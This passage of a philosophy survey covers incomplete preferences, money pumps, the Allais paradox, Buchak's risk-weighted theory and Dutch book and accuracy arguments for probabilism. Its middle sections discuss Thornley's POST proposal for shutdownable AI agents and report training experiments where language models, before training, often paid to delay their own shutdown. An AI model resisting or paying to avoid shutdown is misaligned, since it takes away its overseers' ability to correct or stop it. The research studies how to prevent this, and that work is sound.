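*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops the idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent considers the plans that its preferences currently allow and rejects any that it would earlier have rejected in favour of a better one. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule cannot be forced into a sure loss, and never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even when its preferences would permit it to. The collector lacks the second property if she decides each swap separately.

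The proofs do not require transitivity, only that no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next contains a strict preference. They also cover choices under uncertainty. The result holds for an agent that simply starts on whatever plan now looks acceptable, if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. For an agent that uses backward induction, it holds without this restriction.

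Petersen also considers whether the rule might gradually complete the agent's preferences. Each arbitrary choice rules out some later ones, so after enough choices the agent might behave as if it ranked everything. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the direction arbitrarily. The comparison works less well if the agent later meets options it had never considered. For such cases without chance events, Petersen proves that the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how complete the agent's preferences can become. If no new options appear, the preferences do not become any more complete.

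### Replies to Thornley

One reply tries to supply the missing theorem by combining money pumps with the Complete Class Theorem. It uses a pump to establish transitivity. Its argument for completeness is that if the agent cannot compare two options, the trader can swap them in whichever direction completes a pump, since an agent without a preference will presumably not object. Given transitivity and completeness, the Complete Class Theorem implies that the agent maximises expected utility.

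Thornley answered that the first pump shows only that preferences must be acyclic, which is a weaker requirement than transitivity, and that the second assumes the agent will accept any swap between incomparable options, when an agent with Thornley's policy will refuse some. The critic then compared such agents to rocks, which avoid dominated strategies only because they want nothing, and asked for an example of something powerful that is neither Bayesian nor dominated. Thornley replied that a rock can be represented as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete, whereas an agent of any power could have a gap in its preferences like the collector's. This reply answers the logical point but doesn't describe in any detail how such an agent would act, which is what the critic wanted.

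Another critic offered a small theorem that does rest on avoiding exploitation. If an agent has a price for every switch from one possible world to another, and no loop of switches earns a trader money, then the agent's preferences are transitive in a certain sense. Thornley accepts the theorem but says it falls well short of establishing expected utility maximisation. The critic acknowledged that the theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds.

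A more troubling example involves an agent whose preferences are neither complete nor transitive. It prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, so when offered A or C it sometimes takes C. Suppose that if it takes C, it will be offered a swap to B for a penny, and then a swap from B to A for another penny. The agent foresees that taking C would leave it with A and two pennies less, so it will pay a penny to take A at once. In effect, it pays to avoid being offered more options. Thornley is inclined to call this behaviour irrational, but notes that the agent never ends up with something worse than another available option. Thornley came to doubt, however, that we should assume agents know their future offers when we predict AI behaviour. Without that assumption, a money pump against this agent does work.

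In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) model incomplete preferences as those of a group of subagents that each maximize a different utility function. The subagents can gain by making contracts with one another, and those contracts would tend to make the group's preferences complete. Thornley objects, in a comment on the post, that they consider only short-sighted agents that decide trade by trade and let any subagent veto a change. An agent that plans ahead can avoid the losses without completing its preferences.

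Thornley denies that money pumps would push an agent deliberately built with incomplete preferences to complete them later. Even if this is right, complete preferences might still emerge from ordinary training. Thornley concedes that someone who built the most powerful agent possible, without understanding much about how it worked, could well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximizer.

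### Building agents with gaps

This matters because Thornley wants to build such agents. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) calls the project constructive decision theory. The designer looks for simple conditions that training can instil and that together produce a desirable agent, rather than asking which conditions rationality imposes. Here, a desirable agent is one that does not resist being shut down.

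Complete preferences make it hard to design an agent that has no reason to influence when it is shut down. Suppose such an agent is indifferent between a short and a long "trajectory", meaning a possible course of its operation from start to shutdown. Any improvement to the long one will make it prefer to keep running, and any improvement to the short one will make it prefer to stop. It has no reason to influence shutdown only if the two are exactly balanced. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Among trajectories of the same length, it may prefer those with more paperclips, for example. Between trajectories of different lengths, it always has a preferential gap, meaning that it prefers neither, however much better one of them becomes.

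In this work, lacking a preference means choosing at random, which might suggest that the agent would resist shutdown half the time. But outside a toy environment the agent can only shift the probabilities of different lengths, and Thornley argues that a competent agent will not pay for such a shift. Someone with no preference between the flavours on a prize wheel would not pay a dollar to bias the spin. Suppose an agent that makes paperclips has these options:

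| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but an agent with POST allows it, because resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, and it does not value making late shutdown more likely. The argument covers only cases in which resisting involves some such loss. Thornley notes that these agents have complete preferences once deployed, since every real option then gives some probability to each possible shutdown time. Under further conditions, they maximize expected utility as if they could not affect when shutdown comes. The gaps in their preferences are needed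 in training and in the derivation, but do not make the deployed agents indecisive.

An agent with POST could protect itself from money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. Thornley accepts that some philosophers call this irrational, but thinks it matters little whether they are right, as long as designers can train an artificial agent to behave that way.

### Training experiments

In the first test, Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks that had to navigate unfamiliar grids. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. The agent runs through the same grid many times, and collecting a coin of value c in run i earns it a reward of

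λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs. The first factor discourages repeating a length. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, repeating the first run's length in the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. Since the agent cannot observe or remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose lengths at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

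On 200 test grids, agents trained in this way scored about 0.75 out of 1 for choosing randomly between lengths, while agents with ordinary rewards scored 0. They also collected about 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64–67% for the agents with ordinary rewards. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept the agents from fitting too closely to the training grids.

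A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. During training, the models chose between shorter and longer runs on tasks such as writing a policy memo. A separate test then let them accept a lower score to make a longer run more likely. In one example, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of being shut down early with a score of 4 and a 40% chance of being shut down late with a score of 9. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30% by accepting a score one point lower in either case. This would raise its expected score from 6 to 6.5, but an agent that was neutral about shutdown would refuse.

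| Model | Probability of choosing a longer run | Probability of paying to delay shutdown | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.995 | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 0.487 | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 0.789 | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 0.502 | 0.23 | 0% |

The models had not been trained on choices of this second kind, so the improvement is some evidence that the derivation holds for real systems. But the theory predicts that a neutral agent will never pay, and these models would still pay between a fifth and a third of the time if their choices were sampled from their probabilities. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown even when delaying it would have improved its score at every length, which goes beyond neutrality. In every test, the model only picked an option from a written list and had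 no means to resist an actual shutdown.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such agents sacrifice too much performance. Suppose a run lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, no matter how many coins it could collect in the extra steps. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying tax whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had anticipated a similar comparison. The tax-dodger's reasoning fails because he prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. An agent with POST has no preference between a short run and a long one, so by its own standards it loses nothing.

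That reply shows the agent is not making a mistake, but its users may still lose the extra coins. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful anyway. The coin experiments cannot settle this, because they measure performance relative to the length the agent happened to choose.

Thorstad also questions whether shutdown is a hard enough problem to justify the loss in performance. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that cares even moderately about human preferences might comply even if its own preferences rank every pair of options. Thornley intends POST as a safeguard in case training fails to produce an agent that cares in this way. So how much performance a designer should give up for POST depends on how likely that failure is, which is a question about training methods, not rationality.

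## Independence, and what people do when it conflicts with their choices

Under Independence, an agent's preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. If you prefer visiting Rome to visiting Paris, you should also prefer a coin toss between Rome and a day at home to a coin toss between Paris and a day at home. Neither toss can give you both a trip and the day at home, so the day at home seems to have no bearing on which trip is better. This is different from getting several things together, when a preference for one can depend on the others, as someone may prefer tea to coffee only when there is milk.

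Leonard Savage used a similar idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) for choices where nobody supplies the probabilities. His example is a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) explain in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that he introduced it informally, to motivate two of his formal postulates. One of these, P2, requires that when two options have the same outcome unless a certain event occurs, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what that shared outcome is.

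P2 and Independence are not mathematically equivalent, although the first decision theorists often ran them together. The best-known counterexample threatens both.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices in 1952. With the sums usual today, the first is between these gambles:

- Gamble 1: $1 million for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

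The second choice is between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because they don't want to risk losing a guaranteed fortune. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because they are likely to end up with nothing either way and $5 million is a much better prize.

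No utility function fits both preferences. If u gives the utility of each sum in millions, the first preference requires

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0). The second preference requires

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1), which contradicts the first result. The contradiction holds for any utilities, so assuming that the fifth million matters less than the first doesn't remove it.

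We can see the conflict with Independence by treating a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million as a single prize. Gamble 1 then gives an 11% chance of $1 million, and Gamble 2 gives an 11% chance of this prize. Both also give an 89% chance of $1 million. Gambles 3 and 4 offer the same two 11% chances, but with an 89% chance of nothing. Only the shared part has changed, so Independence requires the preference to stay the same, yet it reverses. As Mongin (2019) points out in *The Allais paradox*, this reasoning assumes that the agent treats a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as equivalent to a simple lottery with the same final chances. One could keep Independence and reject that assumption, but an ideal agent that is good at probability would be unlikely to do so.

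Mongin also argues that economists have misread Allais. Since the late 1970s they have mostly used his example as evidence that expected utility theory describes people badly. Allais meant it as an argument about how a rational person chooses, and claimed that very prudent people would choose Gambles 1 and 4. One could defend these choices by counting regret as part of the outcome, since getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just getting nothing. The choices would then be consistent with Independence, but we would have to decide which distinctions between outcomes are legitimate, as with the coffee drinker.

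Daniel Ellsberg's example raises a similar problem, but none of its options guarantees a prize. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is black, but would rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. The two choices differ only in the prize for yellow, which is nothing under both options in the first choice and $100 under both in the second.

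### How Savage changed his mind

Allais put a version of these choices to Savage over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, and so broke an axiom of the theory that he was presenting there. He later described the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
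| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, it makes no difference which gamble Savage picks from either pair. He therefore looked only at tickets 1 to 11, where the two pairs are identical. Both choices then depend on whether he would give up a certain $1 million for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. He found that he would not, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that in doing so "I have corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his original choices.

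The table illustrates the sure-thing principle but is not an independent argument for it, because the principle itself recommends ignoring tickets 12 to 100 when they pay the same on both sides. Allais could reply that those tickets do matter, because they determine whether the chooser is giving up a certainty. Someone who saw the table first could also "correct" themselves in the other direction, by adding up the overall chances and noticing that only Gamble 1 is certain to pay something. Savage assumed that the intuition about tickets should prevail over the intuition about whole gambles.

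The principle also did not determine which preference Savage should change, so he decided by consulting his own taste. A person who would take the 10-in-11 chance could instead restore consistency by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) defend Savage's procedure against a more general worry. The philosopher John Broome doubts that people can reason their way to satisfying a requirement just by coming to believe that rationality imposes it. Savage wrote that he would use his axioms mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency" (quoted in Staras, 2019, *The Relationship Between Rationality and Reasoning in Rational Choice and Behavioural Economics*). But when he considered Allais's gambles, he reasoned about the tickets and the money, without using any premise about what rationality requires. Dietrich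 and colleagues conclude that a person can come to satisfy the axioms by reasoning. They do not think this entitles economists to treat other people's violations as errors.

### Testing the axioms on other people

Savage had a reason to defend his own theory, so researchers have tested whether other people react as he did. MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, gave business executives problems of this kind and then discussed the axioms with them. Many came to see their violations as mistakes, but they may have felt pressure to agree with the expert interviewing them.

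In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 subjects make Allais-type choices, read an argument against the position they had taken, and choose again. Violating the sure-thing principle was still the most common pattern. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer experiments with real payments support the result. In one experiment with 147 people, 32 of the 60 who began by violating the principle conformed after reading Savage's argument, and 31 of the 87 who began by obeying it switched to Allais's pattern after reading Allais's argument. The share who violated the principle therefore stayed at about 41%, although only 19% violated it both times. At first, the violations were split about evenly between Allais's pattern and its opposite. By the end, 50 people had Allais's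 pattern and 11 had the opposite one.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the axioms before giving them any gambles. Their 110 laboratory subjects, mostly undergraduates, saw six axioms as diagrams with coloured circles for lotteries. For each axiom, they decided whether to have a choice made for them according to the axiom or to make that choice themselves. They also saw the reverse of each axiom, to check whether they would accept any rule they were shown. They then chose between lotteries that were likely to produce violations. Whenever their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they could drop the rule, change the choices or leave both as they were. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

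Independence did well at the first stage, where 83% accepted it and 14% accepted its reverse. But 75% of those who accepted it later violated it at least once, and they responded to those conflicts much less favourably than to conflicts with transitivity. A further 500 people took a shorter version online:

| Rule and sample | Violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule |
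|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, laboratory | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Reverse of Independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

(The remaining subjects did both or made changes that left a conflict.)

Across all six axioms in the laboratory, subjects changed their choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence that many violations are mistakes. The online results undermine that interpretation for Independence. Subjects changed their choices as readily to fit the reverse of the axiom, which nobody defends, as to fit the axiom itself. The online subjects may have paid less attention, and those who understood the task better were more likely to accept Independence initially. But people with above-average scores on a test of reflective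 thinking dropped Independence about as often as they changed their choices to fit it (30% against 27%), while those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom.

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd reversed rules had made the real axioms look better than they are. They left those rules out, displayed the lotteries so that subjects could see where they might regret a choice, and let everyone revise every decision. They tested branch independence, under which a preference between two lotteries should not change when a payoff they share is replaced by another in both. The Allais choices violate this rule directly. Only 40% of the 237 subjects accepted it, compared with 82% in the earlier experiment. However, 83% of the 237 still accepted the rule against choosing a lottery with worse chances throughout.

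Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up accepting the axiom and changing the choices to fit it, and as intentional if the subject ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. About 70% of the violations they could classify, over four axioms, were intentional. This may overstate principled disagreement, since someone who declines to let a rule choose for them may simply want to make their own choices. The researchers also picked lotteries where obeying the axioms could lead to regret, which gave subjects a reason to violate them.

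### What endorsement can show

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed that a way of behaving is rational for a person if they don't wish to change it after someone has explained the analysis to them. By this test, Independence has authority for Savage and the 32 people who followed his argument, but not for people who understood the argument and kept to Allais's pattern.

An ideal agent is supposed to be free of inattention and confusion, so considered judgements are better evidence about it than first reactions. Some violations look like failures to think a problem through. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Eldar Shafir describe people who would choose an option if they knew an event had occurred, or knew it had not, but who hold back when they don't know. A student may want a holiday to celebrate passing an exam or to recover from failing it, yet lack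 a clear reason to book one before the results arrive. Few people would defend that hesitation once they saw what they were doing. The Allais pattern is different, because explaining the case for and against it leads some people to adopt it.

The experiments therefore count against the claim that Independence is self-evident to anyone who understands it. They do not refute the axiom as a requirement of rationality. Wider agreement would not prove it either, since acceptance fell by half when the presentation changed. It is also hard to generalise from people to other agents. If people choose Gamble 1 because they dread regret, an agent without regret might have no reason to choose it. That agent would then obey the axiom because of what it happens to care about, which is no reason to think an agent with other concerns should obey it.

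### Buchak's case for caring about risk

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that the Allais choices can be rational without any appeal to regret. In expected utility theory, an agent has utilities for outcomes and credences in events, and the theory fixes how the two combine. Buchak adds a third element, a function r that measures how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better than the worst case. If an option's possible outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, its value is

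u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because it weights uncertain improvements by less than their probability.

Suppose such a cautious agent assigns utility 0 to winning nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million. Gamble 1 is worth 1, and Gamble 2 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and Gamble 4 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. The agent therefore prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as Allais's prudent people do. Reducing the chance of winning at least $1 million by one percentage point lowers a gamble's value by 0.0199 when the prize was certain, but by only 0.0021 when the chance was 11%.

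Buchak's defence is that rationality requires agents to take suitable means to their ends but leaves open how to weigh the worst possible outcome against the best. Someone who will face a choice only once gets one of its outcomes, not the average. They may reasonably care about the minimum or the spread as well as the average, just as they may reasonably prefer one outcome to another. On this view, tickets 12 to 100 matter because they affect the minimum and spread of the whole gamble, even though they pay the same whichever option the agent chooses.

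### Paying to avoid an offer

Buchak's cautious agent runs into trouble when it makes choices one after another, as we can see by applying the pump for Independence from *Money-Pump Arguments*. On its own, a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, to the agent, so it prefers that chance to a certain million. Suppose the agent has a certain million, and a trader offers to go away for a dollar. If the agent refuses, there is an 11% chance that the trader will come back and offer the 10-in-11 chance in exchange for the million.

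The agent knows that it would accept that offer, and that refusing to pay would therefore leave it with Gamble 2. It pays because it prefers a million minus a dollar to Gamble 2. But it could have kept the whole million by refusing both offers.

An agent that shares Savage's preference for the certain million, but keeps his original choices, avoids this version but is vulnerable to another. It starts with Gamble 4. If the 11% event occurs, it will be offered a certain million in exchange for its 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and it knows it would accept. That would turn Gamble 4 into Gamble 3, which it likes less, so it pays a dollar to prevent the offer.

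Gustafsson also gives a pump that uses the two Allais preferences directly and works whichever of these tastes the agent has. A coin toss decides whether the agent gets Gamble 3 or Gamble 2. After the toss, the agent would pay two dollars to swap Gamble 3 for Gamble 4, or Gamble 2 for Gamble 1. But before the toss, its overall chances are the same with or without those swaps: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. The agent foresees that it will pay two dollars without improving those chances, so it pays one dollar at the start to stop the trader from making the offers. The pump assumes that an agent prefers the same chances with a smaller fee, which even a very cautious person should accept. It doesn't assume completeness or transitivity.

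However, these pumps work only against preferences that reverse. The axiom in the representation theorem also forbids an agent to prefer A to B while being indifferent between A-or-C and B-or-C at the same odds. Gustafsson handles this case by subtracting a charge from A that is small enough for the agent still to prefer A to B. The charge makes A-or-C worse, so by transitivity the agent now prefers B-or-C to it. This is a reversal, so the pump applies. Any doubts about transitivity therefore also apply to the argument for the full axiom, as do doubts about completeness, which Gustafsson uses to rule out the possibility that the mixtures are incomparable.

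R. A. Briggs raises a similar objection to Buchak's theory in "Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle" (2015), showing that agents who violate the principle can adopt a strategy that is worse than some available alternative in every possible state of the world. In the first pump, refusing both offers leaves the agent a dollar better off whether or not the trader would have come back. This is awkward for a theory meant as a guide to getting what one wants, since caution is no reason to accept a certain loss.

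A defender of Buchak can reply that the better strategy was not available, since the agent could not make its later self refuse the second offer. Gustafsson would answer, as he does for the coffee drinker, that the agent's own preferences made that strategy unavailable.

### Sticking to the plan

Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that an agent can simply be resolute. It plans to refuse both offers, and when the trader comes back, it refuses because that was the plan. It keeps its million and pays nothing, so it does better than an agent that reconsiders at every step. (Some proposed designs for AI agents also keep to an earlier plan.)

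Gustafsson asks what such an agent prefers when the second offer arrives. If it still prefers the 10-in-11 chance, it goes against its own preference by sticking to the plan. The plan was worth adopting because it led to something better than paying the dollar, but the alternative now is to drop the plan and get something the agent likes more. If adopting the plan changed its preferences, it had to give up the original ones to escape the pump, which suggests that something was wrong with them. If the plan made it unable to accept the offer, it must have had the option to bind itself at the start. The original problem didn't include that option, and if we add it, we can also make it too expensive to use.

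The collector with the egg and the album could keep to her policy without acting against a preference, but the agent with the million can do so only if its preferences depend on the past.

Mark Machina proposed in 1989 that an agent that cares about the shape of a whole gamble should not stop caring about parts of it once they can no longer happen. When the trader comes back, Machina's agent remembers that it has already faced an 89% chance of keeping its million. It evaluates its options as parts of the gamble it faced at the start, so it still sees a choice between Gamble 1 and Gamble 2 and turns the offer down. It doesn't act against any preference, and it is in a similar position to the mother who cares which child won the toss.

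Gustafsson thinks it irrational for an agent to care for its own sake about a risk it has already run, since that risk cannot affect what it will get. Many people would agree, but Allais's prudent people deny something close to this. They think that what happens on the other 89 tickets bears on the choice about the first 11. An agent that thinks those tickets matter only until the draw excludes them is open to the money pump. But someone who thinks they matter because the whole gamble matters has little reason to disregard them after the draw, and will find Decision-Tree Separability no more obvious than Independence.

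## Degrees of belief that obey the probability rules

In the Allais choices, the chances come with the gambles. An agent that has to judge for itself how likely something is needs credences, and probabilism is the view that these credences should obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three rules:

- No credence is lower than 0.
- A logical truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", has credence 1. (Real reasoners often cannot meet this demand.)
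- If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

The third rule, additivity, constrains credences the most. It will either rain tomorrow or not, and not both, so the credence that it will rain and the credence that it won't must add up to 1.

An agent might have credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. Almost everyone would agree that this agent has made a mistake, but it is harder to explain why.

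### The betting argument

One explanation is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" (1926). An agent that pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way.

A trader can exploit violations of the other rules too. If the agent will sell a ticket on a logical truth for 90 cents, the trader buys it and collects $1. Conversely, John Kemeny and R. S. Lehman proved independently in 1955 that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to an agent whose prices obey the rules. The argument needs this result because obeying the rules would not protect an agent if every agent were exploitable.

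Alan Hájek noticed that the same prices could also make the agent money. If someone bought both tickets from it for $1.20, it would gain 20 cents for certain, so the same kind of argument could apparently be made for breaking the rules. Hájek repairs the original argument by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then also sell both tickets for $1.20 and could make the same certain gain, but it would never buy them at that price.

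All this concerns prices. To draw a conclusion about credences, the argument needs the premise that an agent with credence p in a claim should regard p dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Brian Hedden objects that this already assumes part of probabilism. Suppose the agent uses both of its credences to work out the expected value of buying the rain ticket at price x. It weights the gain of 1 − x by its credence in rain, and the loss of x by its credence in no rain:

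0.6 × (1 − x) − 0.6 × x = 0.6 − 1.2x.

This is zero when x is 50 cents, so the agent would pay 50 cents for each ticket and get its dollar back. To get 60 cents, we would have to weight the loss by 0.4, the credence in no rain that the agent would have if it obeyed the rules.

Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, suggests replying that the agent may pay 60 cents for a ticket even if expected utility recommends another price. The agent would then be permitted to take a certain loss, which may be enough to fault the agent. But someone who prices tickets by expected utility will ask why paying 60 cents is permissible at all.

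### Fair singly and fair together

The argument also assumes that bets that are fair individually are fair together. Frederic Schick attacked this package assumption in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might risk two dollars on either of two bets, hoping to win enough for a newspaper, but refuse to take both because he could lose both and have to walk home.

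We can avoid this example by stating the prizes in utility instead of dollars, but the weather tickets raise another difficulty. The agent can see that the two tickets together are certain to pay a dollar, so it may value each ticket at 60 cents on its own and the pair at a dollar. Once it has bought one, it refuses to pay 60 cents for the other, which is now worth only 40 cents more to it.

Ramsey thought it absurd for an agent's choice to depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Brad Armendt develops this idea in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, where he aims to set out what the betting argument presupposes rather than to compel anyone to accept it. On his account, an agent that evaluates the same option in two ways has a divided mind. But Schick's critic, who objects to adding up the values of bets in a package, can reply that a ticket's value depends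 on what else the agent holds, so the agent is not evaluating the same thing twice.

The package assumption is also close to additivity. In a horse race, a ticket on horse A and a ticket on horse B together pay exactly what a single ticket on "A or B" pays. So if the pair is worth the sum of the two tickets' prices, the single ticket is worth that sum too. If credences fix prices, the credence that A or B will win is then the sum of the two separate credences, as additivity requires. Someone who doubts additivity therefore has reason to doubt the package assumption.

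David Christensen tries to avoid these problems by considering only "simple agents", which value nothing but money and value every dollar equally. He argues that if incoherent credences are defective in a simple agent, they are defective in any agent. However, the simple agent goes wrong because of its credences and preferences together, and the same credences might do no harm with different preferences.

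### Judging credences by the choices they lead to

Pettigrew's objection to money pumps also applies to betting arguments. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* describes Joachim, who has credence 0.6 that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 0.3 that she is an astrophysicist. He would pay £50 for a bet that pays £100 if she is both, and for £40 he would sell a bet that pays £100 if she is an astrophysicist. Together these bets lose him at least £10. But Joachim might be willing only to buy bets on Sarah's profession, never to sell them. If he had all the expectations and feelings that usually go with a credence of 0.3, we would still say that he had that credence, yet he would avoid the sure loss because he would refuse to sell the second bet.

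It isn't enough for credences to make such bets very likely. Suppose an agent has credence 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 claims, exactly one of which is true. To be certain of a profit, a trader must buy a ticket on every claim. If each credence has a 99% chance of leading the agent to sell the matching ticket, independently of the others, the trader will get all 1,000 tickets only about once in 23,000 attempts.

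Pettigrew responds to the suggestion that each credence merely gives the agent some reason to bet by arguing that consistent beliefs can also give reasons for a losing series of choices. Believing that a car is two years old gives me some reason to pay £5,000 for it, and believing that it has done 200,000 miles gives me some reason to sell it for £500. Acting on each belief in turn would lose me £4,500, but anyone who considered both beliefs together would not pay £5,000.

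A defender could restate the betting argument as a reductio, as with the money-pump argument against cyclic preferences. But to show that rationality would require the losing bets, the defender must still assume that credences fix betting prices and that the agent should evaluate each bet separately.

### Closeness to the truth

Joyce's accuracy argument relies on a measure such as the Brier score instead of bets. Adding up the squared distances from the truth for both claims gives these totals, where lower is better:

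| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

Credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain are closer to the truth than any other pair of equal credences, whether or not it rains. If we plot the credence in rain along one side of a square and the credence in no rain along an adjacent side, the two possible truths are opposite corners, and credences that add up to 1 lie on the diagonal between them. An agent whose credences are off the diagonal can get closer to both corners by moving straight towards it.

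Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, states a general theorem that Predd and colleagues published in 2009. If credences break the probability rules, some credences that obey the rules are more accurate in every possible case. If credences obey the rules, no others are more accurate in some cases and at least as accurate in the rest. The theorem places four conditions on the measure of accuracy:

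- The total score is the sum of the scores for individual claims.
- The score for each claim varies continuously with the credence.
- That score depends only on the credence and on whether the claim is true.
- The measure is strictly proper.

To get from the theorem to probabilism, we also need the premise that an agent should not have a set of credences if another set is certain to be more accurate and is not itself dominated.

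The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes one of the awkward cases for this premise, which comes from Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. An agent knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. By the Brier score, credences of 0.55 and 0.45 are certain to be more accurate. But no pair of credences that is certain to be more accurate keeps the 0.7 in heads that the evidence supports. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would fit the evidence and obey the probability rules, but they would be less accurate than the agent's own if the coin landed tails. The agent might reasonably prefer to keep the credence that matches its evidence.

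In another case, a mind reader controls whether a claim is true, and will make it true if the agent has credence 0.8 in it and 0.1 in its denial. Any other credences will be less accurate. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that probabilism fails here, and limit the premise to cases in which the agent's credences do not affect the facts.

### What strict propriety requires

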